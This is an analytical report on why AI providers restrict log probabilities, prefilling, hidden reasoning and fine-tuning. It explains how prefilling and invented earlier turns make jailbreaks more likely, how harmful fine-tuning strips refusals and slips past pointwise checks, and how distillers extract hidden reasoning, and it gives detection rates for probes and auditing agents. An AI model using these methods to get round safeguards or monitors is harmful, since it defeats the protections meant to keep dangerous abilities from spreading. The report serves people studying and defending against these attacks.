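Hiding token probabilities does least against membership inference, as the older experiments on classifiers suggested. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) estimated the missing probabilities from the text of replies alone and used them to test whether given texts were in the training data of three hosted models. When set to wrongly flag 5% of texts that weren't in the training data, the test correctly flagged 22% of those that were for Claude 4.5 Haiku, 37% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 42% on average across those two and GPT-5-Chat. On open models, it matched or beat many methods that use the real probabilities.

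The labels for the hosted models are uncertain because their providers don't publish their training data. The method also takes 960 requests for a 32-word passage (ten samples per word in each of three contexts), so withholding probabilities does make large-scale testing expensive. Honest investigators face the same expense, such as an author who wants to know whether a company trained on their book.

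### Which models still return them

Providers have restricted log probabilities and sampling settings (temperature, top-k and top-p) at about the same time. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p. If three tokens have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, a top-p of 0.9 drops the third and raises the other two to about 74% and 26%.

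OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove temperature, top-p and log probabilities from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no setting that turns reasoning off, so they never accept these fields.

Anthropic doesn't return log probabilities for Claude, according to a survey of APIs by Liu and colleagues. More recently, it has also withdrawn three sampling settings: temperature, top-p and top-k. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* dates their removal to Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit all three. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* gives the limits: temperature must be 1 or unset, top-p must be unset or at least 0.99 and below 1, and top-k is unavailable.

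Google has reversed its position on offering log probabilities. When it introduced them for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) promoted them as a way to build "smarter, more reliable, and context-aware applications". In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, the developer J_Kvt later asked on Google's forum whether their absence from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash was a fault. The reply was that the absence was intentional and that 3.X models no longer return them. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, another developer found that the fields were also missing from Google's newer way of sending requests.

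| Models | Log probabilities | Temperature and top-p |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Only with reasoning off |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | No | Developers must omit them |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | Ignored |

The entry on Gemini's sampling settings comes from a blog post by the software developer Vincent Schmalbach, who cites Google's migration guide. Support for logit bias is harder to establish, since neither OpenAI's guide nor Anthropic's mentions it. A developer who tested the settings of OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest, an earlier model, found that it accepted a logit bias but not log probabilities.

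OpenAI and Anthropic give no reason for these limits where they set them out, and neither does the reply on Google's forum. However, Carlini and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google made the 2024 changes in response to a specific attack.

OpenAI's rule has a plausible technical reason. Once a model has reached an answer in its reasoning trace, it may assign that answer a probability close to 1 when writing it out, whether or not the answer is correct. The log probability of the visible answer would then mostly measure how reliably the model copies its own conclusion. This would explain why OpenAI links the restriction to reasoning, but a wish to keep the trace secret would explain it too.

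The limits on sampling don't look designed to reduce leaks either. Kaneko and Baldwin found that models leaked less at lower temperatures, but Anthropic has fixed the temperature at 1. Liu and colleagues, however, recommend limiting customers' control over sampling because their worst-case attacker depends on it. Both restrictions may hinder some attacks even if they weren't introduced for that purpose.

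### What developers lose

Suppose the online shop wants its assistant to pass angry messages to staff. It asks the model whether each message is angry and reads the probability of "yes". Missing an angry customer is worse for the shop than an unnecessary check, so it passes on every message with a probability above 20%. If the API returns only text, a message that the model rates at 30% will usually come back as "no". The shop could ask 100 times and count the answers, but this would cost 100 times as much and still leave a standard error of about 5 percentage points. It could also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, but it would have to check how accurate those numbers are.

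A product that relies on such a threshold can suddenly stop working. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer posted code for a classifier that requested five log probabilities at a temperature of 0. The code had worked until that day, when Google's service began rejecting the request. Google had limited the feature before. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer reported reaching a daily limit on requests with log probabilities after three calls.

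Researchers who use the same signal have to rely on old models. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) tests whether agents choose actions because of material that shouldn't count in favour of those actions. The full test needs scores for particular tokens, which closed APIs don't supply. The researchers therefore ran a weaker version that compares the log probabilities of "yes" and "no". Of the closed models they tried, only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini worked, while the others rejected the request or returned nothing usable.

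Without a temperature setting, developers also lose most of their ability to get the same reply twice. If the most likely token has a probability of 99% at every step of a 100-token reply, a model running at a temperature of 1 will choose that token at every step only 37% of the time. At a temperature of 0 it nearly always will, although Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* says that a small amount of variation remains.

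Developers have complained about this on several forums. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, one wrote that losing the temperature setting had unexpectedly broken their code and that they had returned to GPT-4.1, partly because it behaved more reliably. In *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, another objected that Anthropic had made the change on the day of release, with no transition period. Google's approach breaks less code but is easier to miss, because Gemini accepts the request and ignores the setting. EvoLink, a company that sells access to models, quotes Google as planning to return an error in future model generations. These problems are easy to reproduce, though forum posts can't establish how common they are.

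### Noticing that a model has changed

A provider can update a hosted model without telling anyone, and products built on it may then work less well. Users can detect such changes by tracking log probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single token many times, average the log probabilities, and compare the averages with those from an earlier date. They use averages because the values vary slightly from one request to the next. Their test can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and it costs about a thousandth as much as other methods.

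Access to log probabilities can greatly reduce the number of requests needed to detect a change in a model. Suppose a token's log probability averages −0.41, varies by about 0.02 between requests, and falls to an average of −0.42 after an update, which means the token's probability has fallen from 66.4% to 65.7%. With 100 requests before the update and 100 after, the difference is about 3.5 times its standard error, which is fairly strong evidence of a change. Someone who could only count how often the token appears would need about 125,000 requests before and 125,000 after for equally strong evidence.

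Finlayson and colleagues found that complete lists of scores can also show what kind of change a provider has made. If the scores change but are still mixtures of the same basic lists, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the basic lists change too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. They see this as a reason for providers not to close the leak, since it lets customers hold providers to account.

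Recovering the complete list of token scores requires a logit bias, but Chauvin and colleagues' test and the shop's threshold need only the scores of a few likely tokens. A provider could therefore return a short list and offer no logit bias. Judging by the evidence from 2024, this would protect the last layer, and customers could still set thresholds and watch for changes. The remaining risk is that even a short list reveals something about the input, which matters mainly if the shop passes the scores on to its own customers.

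Companies that resell access to other developers' models can save money by substituting a cheaper model for the one they advertise. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines how customers could detect this and lists the relevant documentation of eleven services. Substitution is hardest to detect when a reseller does it in only a small share of replies. Honest resellers also differ in their temperature and other settings, so an unusual reply doesn't prove fraud.

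*API-TAIL* (2026) proposes a test for such cases that needs only the text of the replies from the provider. The auditor runs the advertised model and calculates how likely that model was to produce each reply. This requires the model's weights, so the test works for an open-weight model such as Qwen3.8-27B. Someone who suspects that GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 has changed has neither the weights nor the log probabilities, and can only compare the text of many replies.

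## Why have providers closed off prefilling and the model's reasoning?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets customers of its latest models write the opening words of a reply (prefilling) or read the raw reasoning behind it. Prefilling makes jailbreaks easier, and raw reasoning is useful for training a rival model. The companies have explained the limits on reasoning at length and published some figures on how well those limits work, but they have published much less about prefilling.

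### Why a model continues words it didn't write

A language model generates each token based on all the text before it, including any existing part of the reply. It has no separate record of who wrote that part. If a reply begins "The parcel is late because", the model will nearly always continue with a cause, even if it would normally have started with an apology.

This helps attackers because models tend to refuse in their first few words. Suppose a model opens its reply to a forbidden request with a refusal 99% of the time and with something helpful 1% of the time. Suppose also that it never helps after a refusal, but completes the answer 80% of the time after a helpful opening. Then

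P(harmful answer) = P(helpful opening) × P(completion | helpful opening)

which is 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.8%. If the user writes the helpful opening, the first factor becomes 1 and the probability rises to 80%. The numbers are made up, but a model that almost always refuses can still be easy to misuse if its refusals depend on the opening words.

A customer can also invent an earlier turn of the conversation. The customer's software supplies the earlier replies, so it can include one that the model never wrote and that appears to answer a forbidden question. This differs from prefilling because the model still writes its new reply from the first word, and it can refuse. But the false history may make a helpful opening more likely. If it raises the probability from 1% to 20%, the model in the example gives a harmful answer 16% of the time.

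A provider can stop prefilling by rejecting any request that ends with an unfinished assistant message. It can't simply reject earlier assistant messages, because honest customers have to send them too.

### The argument over prefilling

In *All of Ted Sanders's Comments + Replies*, on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI employee Ted Sanders argued for a ban on prefilling. Sanders wrote that OpenAI disables prefilling in its API "for safety", although it knows that customers love the extra control. As far as Sanders knew, no model defended against it perfectly. Sanders urged Anthropic to disable it too and hoped that all the major providers would follow, arguing that the longer some of them held out, the more likely it was that everyone would give up and offer their models in less safe forms.

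Anthropic's side replied that it allowed prefilling partly because it thought its Constitutional Classifiers could withstand it. These are separate models, introduced in early 2025, that check requests and replies for dangerous content. This reasoning is plausible because a prefilled opening changes what the main model is likely to write next but doesn't stop another model from recognising the result as dangerous. But classifiers cover only the subjects they are trained on, and Davies and colleagues later got past Anthropic's by other means.

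Another participant objected that a ban would give too little protection to justify its drawbacks. They argued that AI companies should prioritize jailbreak resistance only as practice for the more serious problems of future models, and that companies learn nothing useful from removing a field from an API. Another commenter got an older Claude model to answer nearly all of a set of questions on hazardous biology by using only ordinary API access and made-up earlier turns in the conversation, a method that a ban on partial replies alone wouldn't have blocked.

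The disagreement is mainly about how many harmful answers people can get only by prefilling, which nobody in the discussion had measured. Sanders allowed that other jailbreaks might work just as well, in which case a ban would achieve little. I think a ban is still worthwhile for a provider whose customers can control the format of replies another way, because it removes the easiest jailbreak and those customers lose little.

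Anthropic dropped prefilling in early 2026, starting with its Claude 4.6 models, and its earlier answer to Sanders doesn't explain why. The motive may have been technical, since a model that reasons before it answers has no natural place for an answer that has already begun. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model's adaptive mode uses extended reasoning on most requests at the default setting. Sanders's comment is enough to count OpenAI's ban as a deliberate safety measure, although a forum comment is weaker evidence of company policy than an official document. Anthropic would have to give a safety reason for its own ban before that ban could be counted the same way.

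Developers often used prefilling for harmless purposes. The online shop, for example, could start each reply with an opening bracket so that the model filled in a form without greeting the customer first. Developers can now use structured outputs for this. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, they can also no longer force the model to call a tool, which was another way to control how a reply begins.

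Safety researchers also lose a method when providers close off prefilling. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues note in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that tests of alignment and jailbreaks often insert text as if the model had written it. They examine whether models can detect when someone has inserted or edited their earlier messages, since a model that does may behave differently and spoil the test.

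### How reasoning came to be hidden

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it gave a safety argument as well as a commercial one for hiding the raw reasoning. OpenAI wanted to be able to read this reasoning for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating its user. Training it to look acceptable might teach the model to leave out those signs, so OpenAI chose not to train the reasoning to comply with company policies, and didn't want customers to see the uncensored result.

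This is an argument for hiding the trace from the public while the provider reads it. It is unrelated to preventing copying, which is now the main safety reason OpenAI and Anthropic give.

The model may need its earlier reasoning later in a conversation. An agent that has spent ten minutes working out why a program crashes, for example, shouldn't have to start again after its next tool call. Providers would have to store every conversation to keep the trace entirely to themselves, so the API gives customers an encrypted copy to send back.

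Snyk's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* describes a weakness in this arrangement. Researchers in a project led by the ELLIS Institute Tübingen had access to the APIs of most of the providers they examined, and they recovered hidden reasoning word for word. Snyk warns that, besides distilling models, attackers could extract passwords and personal data from agents' logs. A company that publishes a transcript containing an encrypted block may therefore reveal information that nobody at the company has seen.

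### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. An ordinary business could easily reach that number, so a limit on each account would have to be very strict to stop such a campaign.

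OpenAI later reported a campaign aimed specifically at hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators got the models to reproduce the protected text, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) that more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests on 24 and 25 July 2026. The count covers all attempts, whether or not they succeeded. OpenAI concluded that people connected with Moonshot were at the centre of the campaign.

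These accounts come from companies with a commercial interest in the matter, and outsiders can't check their evidence for who was responsible. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that Google has documented similar activity without naming anyone. So three providers report the same kind of attack, and two of them blame particular companies.

Distillation is a safety problem because it copies a model's abilities more readily than its safeguards. Some safeguards, such as classifiers, aren't part of the model, so its replies can't pass them on. Someone who collects replies for training can also leave out the refusals. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that distillation can put powerful models into use without appropriate safety measures. It calls reasoning traces a prime target.

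A company that distils a model could add its own safeguards, but Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) argues that companies have released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities. It also accuses the Chinese developer Zhipu of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading American models. The safety case against distillation would therefore weaken if rivals began to protect their models as well as the companies they copy from do.

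### How much the full trace adds

Customers can still see summaries of the reasoning, and a rival can train a model on those. Hiding the full trace helps only to the extent that a model learns more from the trace than from the summary. Both companies tested this by training some student models on traces and others on summaries, then comparing them.

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on a Chinese financial news site, reports Anthropic's results for traces from Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests whether a model can fix real programming problems. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's experiment used traces from a model of GPT-6 Astra's class working on programming and defensive security. The students started from the same model, trained on either summaries or full traces, and then had a short round of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. OpenAI tested them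 on two benchmarks of cyber ability, with different limits on how much they could reason.

| Test | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (Anthropic) | 71.8% | 80.4% |
| ExploitBench, limit of about 520,000 tokens (OpenAI) | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, limit of about 520,000 tokens (OpenAI) | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| ExploitBench, limit of about 16,000 tokens (OpenAI) | 18.0% | 13.6% |

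Training on full traces instead of summaries added 8 to 10 percentage points when the students could reason at length. At the lower limit, the student trained on summaries did better, perhaps because the student trained on full traces had learned to reason at greater length and reached the limit before finishing. The gap on SEC-bench Pro at the highest limit was larger before the reinforcement learning, when the student trained on full traces scored 13.3% and the one trained on summaries scored 1.5%. Much of the advantage on that test disappeared after a little extra training.

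OpenAI concludes that protecting traces limits the transfer of abilities, and that large numbers of traces from permitted work can teach skills beyond that work. The results support a more modest conclusion, that a rival with only summaries gets a weaker student, but not necessarily a harmless one. Measuring how much the summaries contributed would also require the students' scores before this training.

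### How preserved thinking works

In August 2026 Anthropic began to restrict what customers can do with encrypted reasoning, which it returns in units called thinking blocks. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page, explains that people running distillation campaigns commonly alter the earlier part of a conversation to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. The API now checks for such changes. Suppose the online shop's assistant runs on Claude Fable 5.2:

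1. A customer asks about order 5521. Claude reasons about the request, and the API returns its reply with an encrypted thinking block.
2. The customer writes again. The shop's software sends the block back with the shop's standing instructions, the list of tools and all the earlier messages.
3. The API checks whether everything before the block is the same as when Claude produced it.
4. If it is, Claude can use its earlier reasoning, and the shop pays for the block as input.
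5. If anything has changed, the API returns an error. The shop can instead choose to have the affected blocks removed, in which case Claude answers without them and the API reports which ones it dropped.

The check applies whatever the conversation is about, so it is an interface restriction. It doesn't prevent customers from inventing earlier turns, because it concerns only what comes before a thinking block. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* documentation explains how to add a turn written by another company's model.

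Anthropic also ties each block to the model that produced it. A model can read its own blocks and those of some other models. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 can read blocks from Claude Opus 5.5, but not vice versa. Anthropic says it restricts the transfer of reasoning from more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards. If the shop switches to a model that can't read a block, the API omits the block from that request and doesn't charge for it. When the shop switches back, the original model can read the block again.

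On some models, including Fable 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the account that created a block, or an account linked to it, can use it. If any other account sends the block, the API drops it without an error. Anthropic says this protects private information in shared or leaked transcripts and makes it harder for distillers to move their collected transcripts to new accounts after a ban.

The check on earlier text covers different customers depending on the model:

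| Models | Accounts created before 31 August 2026 | Accounts created since |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Covered | Covered |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku | Not covered | Covered |

Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation there. This spared its established customers, but it also exempted any distiller with an older account. Anthropic ended that exemption only on its newest models. The same rules apply on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

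Someone can also leave the conversation intact and ask Claude to write out its reasoning. Anthropic relies on a content filter to stop that. On Opus 5.5, the API may decline such requests and label them "reasoning_extraction".

### OpenAI's version in GPT-6.2

OpenAI introduced a similar rule with GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) tells developers in one sentence that the models handle reasoning differently when someone edits the earlier part of a conversation. According to 日本時事新聞, if an earlier message changes, the API discards all the reasoning that came after it. OpenAI also prevents older, less protected models from reading the reasoning of newer ones.

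The main difference is what happens by default. An edit that fails Anthropic's check stops the request with an error, so the developer learns of the problem at once. With GPT-6.2, the request goes ahead without the discarded reasoning. This keeps more products running, but the developer may notice only that the product has become slower, more expensive or less accurate.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published three days after the release, presents distillation as a safety issue and describes several layers of defence. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for their reasoning and uses classifiers to check replies for leaked reasoning. The classifiers also check the arguments a model passes to tools, since the model could put its reasoning there instead of in the visible answer.

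### Has distillation fallen?

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that the amount of data distillers harvest has fallen by around 90 to 99%. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Reuters story, quotes the same result as a number of extracted reasoning tokens "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

This is the best available evidence from actual use of the product that distillation has fallen. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so its figures would also show a decline if distillers had learned to avoid detection. Anthropic also can't show how much preserved thinking contributed. When it published the figures in October, the check covered only new accounts. Anthropic was also using its classifiers and, as 许 reports, had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them within two hours of the start of an attack.

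OpenAI's figures come from a laboratory test. Six attacking models tried to extract hidden reasoning, adapting their approach to the replies and seeing only what an outside customer would see. 日本時事新聞 gives the average success rates:

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra with its original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra with updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
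| Reasoning from the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

An attacker who wants traces can choose either target, and their best success rate fell from 54.0% before the changes to 0.9% after them, a factor of 60. This is a smaller reduction than the drop from 54.0% to 0.2% that has attracted the most attention. If each attempt succeeds independently at these rates, a trace used to take about two attempts on average and now takes about 111. That is a large increase if failed attempts lead to bans. But the test compares different models as well as different defences, so it doesn't isolate the effect of discarding reasoning after an edit.

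Both companies penalize repeated attempts. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. 许 reports that Anthropic sets tighter limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning and, since 24 September 2026, has charged for requests that its most accurate filters block. Hiding information offers little protection without such measures, because queries are otherwise cheap.

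Neither company has shown that rival models have become less capable as a result. Distillers can still train on final answers and summaries, or turn to a provider with weaker protection, which Anthropic warns they will do unless other companies defend their models too. The figures support the claim that these two companies have made hidden reasoning much harder to collect. That is necessary for slowing the spread of dangerous abilities, but the figures don't measure whether the spread has slowed.

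### Broken products and repeated work

Honest developers edit conversations for many reasons. When a conversation gets too long for the context window, their software may replace older messages with a summary (compaction). It may also add reminders to earlier messages or change the list of tools during a task. Any of these edits can now invalidate a model's reasoning. Even updating the date in the standing instructions at midnight would cause conversations in progress to fail Anthropic's check.

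Developers can avoid most of these problems by only ever adding to a conversation. The shop, for example, can put the date in a new message at the end. Anthropic thinks developers' own compaction is probably the most common reason they will need to change their software. Both companies offer compaction tools that can keep later reasoning valid. Keeping the beginning of a conversation stable also lets the API reuse more of its earlier processing, which makes replies cheaper and faster.

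When the API drops reasoning, the model may have to repeat it. Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, so repeating 5,000 tokens of reasoning costs 10 cents. If that happens in 10,000 conversations a month, the shop pays an extra $1,000 and its customers wait longer. Anthropic advises developers to use the option to drop blocks only until they have updated their software.

The restrictions also make security problems harder to clean up. Suppose the shop finds that an email in a conversation contains a prompt injection, or that a customer has pasted in a password. Deleting the text isn't enough, because later thinking blocks may repeat it. Anthropic tells developers to remove every thinking block after the point where the text first appears. The agent then carries on without that reasoning, so some of its work is lost.

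The filters are a smaller burden. Anthropic says its extraction classifier wrongly blocks under 0.1% of legitimate requests. A developer who sends a million legitimate requests could therefore have up to about 1,000 blocked, and would still have to pay for them. 日本時事新聞 points out that OpenAI's document gives no such figure. Anthropic says it has also given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers.

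### Losing sight of the working

Hiding the trace also prevents customers from checking how a model reached its answer. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) argues that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to supervise agents. O'Shei concedes that a trace isn't always reliable, but says it often shows the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Without it, the agent may run longer and may do something destructive before anyone notices.

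Suppose the shop's agent issues a refund to the wrong customer. The shop can see the tool call and the order number, and perhaps a summary saying that the agent checked the customer's details. The full trace might show that the agent confused two people with the same surname, or that it followed an instruction hidden in an email. These faults need different fixes, and the shop can't tell which one occurred from a summary that leaves out the relevant sentence.

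Even short progress notes have become harder to see. On Opus 5.5, the text that the model writes between tool calls arrives in thinking blocks, which are empty by default. Anthropic warns that applications that show this text to users will stop displaying it until the developer changes a setting. Developers have no similarly easy way to recover the raw trace.

A provider can monitor a trace that its customers can't see, so O'Shei's complaint doesn't refute OpenAI's argument for o1. OpenAI does this for GPT-6 Astra. According to its *Changelog*, the company checks for signs of misalignment while agents work, and a check can trigger an alert or stop a conversation for review. But the checks are asynchronous, so the agent doesn't wait for the result before it acts. And OpenAI is checking for misalignment in general, whereas the shop knows which refunds it would never approve.

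## What does restricting fine-tuning prevent?

Fine-tuning lets a customer change the model itself, unlike prefilling or seeing its reasoning. Models learn through training to refuse harmful requests, so further training can undo the refusals. A provider can limit who fine-tunes, which models they can alter and which settings they control, or stop offering fine-tuning, as OpenAI is doing on its own platform.

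### How training changes a refusal

The customer uploads examples, each consisting of an input and the reply the model should give. The provider's software measures how unlikely the model finds those replies, then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make them likelier. The measure is the training loss:

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here x is the input, y_t is the t-th token of the desired reply, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token given everything before it. A token with a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the loss, and one with 90% adds about 0.1. Customers can often choose how many times the software goes through the examples, how many it processes at once (the batch size) and how far it moves the weights at each step (the learning rate).

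Fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse across conversations because that tendency is in the weights, whereas a prompt affects only one conversation and doesn't change the weights. The imaginary model from the discussion of prefilling completes 80% of harmful answers after a helpful opening. If fine-tuning raises the probability of such an opening from 1% to 90%, the model gives a harmful answer 72% of the time without any prefilling. Fine-tuning can also raise the 80% completion rate.

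The loss formula may also explain why this takes so little data. Suppose the model has only two possible openings, a refusal and a helpful one. Training on an example with the helpful opening produces an update toward it proportional to 1 − p, where p is that opening's current probability. The update is almost at its maximum size when p is 1%, and a tenth of the maximum when p is 90%. Examples that contradict the safety training therefore change the model fastest.

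### Tests from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1

In 2023 Qi, Henderson and colleagues tested the effects of harmful fine-tuning on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 Chat. They summarise the results in a Stanford HAI policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made it answer a wide range of harmful requests, including kinds that weren't in the examples. The researchers concluded that the training had removed a general restraint and hadn't taught the model anything new.

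Fine-tuning on popular, harmless data sets also weakened the safeguards, though by less. An online shop could therefore train its assistant on polite conversations about parcels and make it more willing to write malware. This may be because the assistant helps in nearly all such examples, which makes it more likely to begin any reply helpfully.

*Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning on 15 harmful or 100 benign examples could remove core safeguards from GPT-4. These results are historical, because the models are obsolete and OpenAI and Amazon have since screened customers' training data.

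Screening training data has not reliably prevented harmful fine-tuning. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) used ordinary access to the companies' fine-tuning services to produce versions of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku that gave detailed answers to nearly any harmful request. OpenAI screened the training data, as did Amazon, which hosted the Claude model, but Google's Vertex AI did not. Fine-tuning jobs on these models cost $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours.

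Murphy and colleagues graded models' answers to 60 forbidden requests from 0 to 1, and their strongest attack scored near the maximum on every model. Specific and convincing answers scored higher, which doesn't guarantee that they were correct. But three of the four OpenAI models they checked did about as well on a general knowledge test after the attack as before it, whereas jailbreak prompts often make a model's answers worse. The researchers advise companies to assume that releasing a model for fine-tuning also releases an equally capable version without safeguards.

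*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that attacks written in cipher, which used to require fine-tuning, now work on some models through prompts alone. Closing a fine-tuning API would not stop these attacks. According to the paper, the easiest defence against the current version is to stop customers from turning reasoning off, which is also an interface restriction. Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's first model to return an error when a customer tries to turn it off.

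The Stanford brief argues that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. But the altered model stays on the provider's computers, so the provider can inspect the training data, monitor how the customer uses the model and delete it. How much safer this makes a closed model depends on how well these measures work.

### Why checking items one by one has limits

Most checks are pointwise, meaning that they judge each training example or reply separately. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, argue that no pointwise check can be enough. Their argument has two premises:

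1. Providers allow harmless requests that contain harmful text. A forum moderator may ask a model to classify a threatening post, for example, and an agent may come across dangerous material on a web page while doing something else.
2. A model's ordinary replies vary. It can word the same judgement in several ways, or choose among several equally good answers.

If both hold, exchanges that look ordinary can together carry information that none of them shows alone. Each exchange breaks no rule, and the model could easily have produced it before the fine-tuning, so a pointwise check has no basis for rejecting it. A stricter check would only reject legitimate exchanges too.

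The argument would no longer apply if a provider made one of its premises false, but this would have serious drawbacks. Making the first false would require the model to refuse all text on dangerous subjects, so it would be useless to moderators and translators. Making the second false would require the model's replies to be uniform.

Davies and colleagues used ordinary access to OpenAI's fine-tuning API to get GPT-4o to answer 98.4% of a set of forbidden multiple-choice questions correctly. Most of the answers also got past stricter monitors that they had built. Each question had four options, so an answer supplied at most 2 bits of information, far less than a page of instructions. They sketch an extension to longer answers but didn't test it, and they don't consider their method the most practical attack.

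The argument doesn't rule out checks that compare many examples or replies, which could find a pattern that no single item reveals. But a customer can upload thousands of examples and mix in irrelevant ones. Davies and colleagues also showed that GPT-4o mini could learn a version of the attack that should be harder to detect with such checks.

### Monitors that read internal activity

The argument also assumes that the monitor has access only to text. A provider can also examine the model's internal activations, which may reveal things about a request that its wording doesn't. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tests this idea on CIFR, a benchmark that includes both harmless fine-tuning jobs and attacks in which a customer trains a model to communicate in encoded text.

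The monitor is a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers there is. As the model finishes reading a request, the probe takes the list of numbers h from one of its middle layers and computes

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w and b are values that the researchers found by training the probe on harmful and harmless requests. A score near 1 means that the request is probably harmful. Because the model has to understand the code in order to answer, its internal activity can reveal the harmful meaning even if the text looks like nonsense or harmless prose.

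The probe detected an average of 99.4% of harmful requests across seven codes. The lowest figure was 96.8%, for one of three codes that the researchers had kept out of its training. On harmless requests, the probe was right at least 99.6% of the time. OpenAI's moderation classifier caught almost none of the harmful encoded requests. A general-purpose language model told to watch for codes caught all the harmful requests in five of the codes, but only 46% and 81% in the other two.

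These results cover only encoded attacks on one model, Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers didn't test the attacks that Davies and colleagues describe, or attackers who know about the probe and try to evade it. The second omission is serious because the attacker chooses the training data and so has some influence over the internal activity that the probe reads. CIFR shows that a monitor can detect harm that isn't visible in the text, but it doesn't refute the argument about pointwise checks.

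### Auditing the finished model

A provider can also test a fine-tuned model before letting the customer use it. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 to do this. The agent could read the training data, question both the original and the fine-tuned model, and run a set of 330 harmful requests, adapting them to anything odd it found in the data. It then scored the fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10. Egler and colleagues tested the agent on five harmless jobs and eight attacks against OpenAI's models, including GPT-4.1. All eight attacks had evaded the existing safeguards.

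With all its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. Running the harmful requests without adapting them caught only 19.4%, because some altered models misbehave only under conditions the attacker knows.

The 56.2% detection rate is fragile because it depends on a single audit. The harmless jobs were audited 100 times in total, so a 1% false alarm rate means one false alarm, and a threshold strict enough to avoid it cut detection to 6.2%. A version of the agent with fewer tools caught 45.3% of attacks with no false alarms, which seems more dependable. Egler and colleagues also attribute part of the error to harmless jobs that had in fact weakened a model's safeguards, in which case the alarm was useful.

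Suppose a provider runs 10,000 fine-tuning jobs a month and ten are malicious. At the headline rates, the agent would flag five or six of the malicious jobs and about 100 legitimate ones. Staff could review that many by hand, but four or five malicious models would still be deployed. Monitoring deployed models might catch some of those.

### What the training loss gives away

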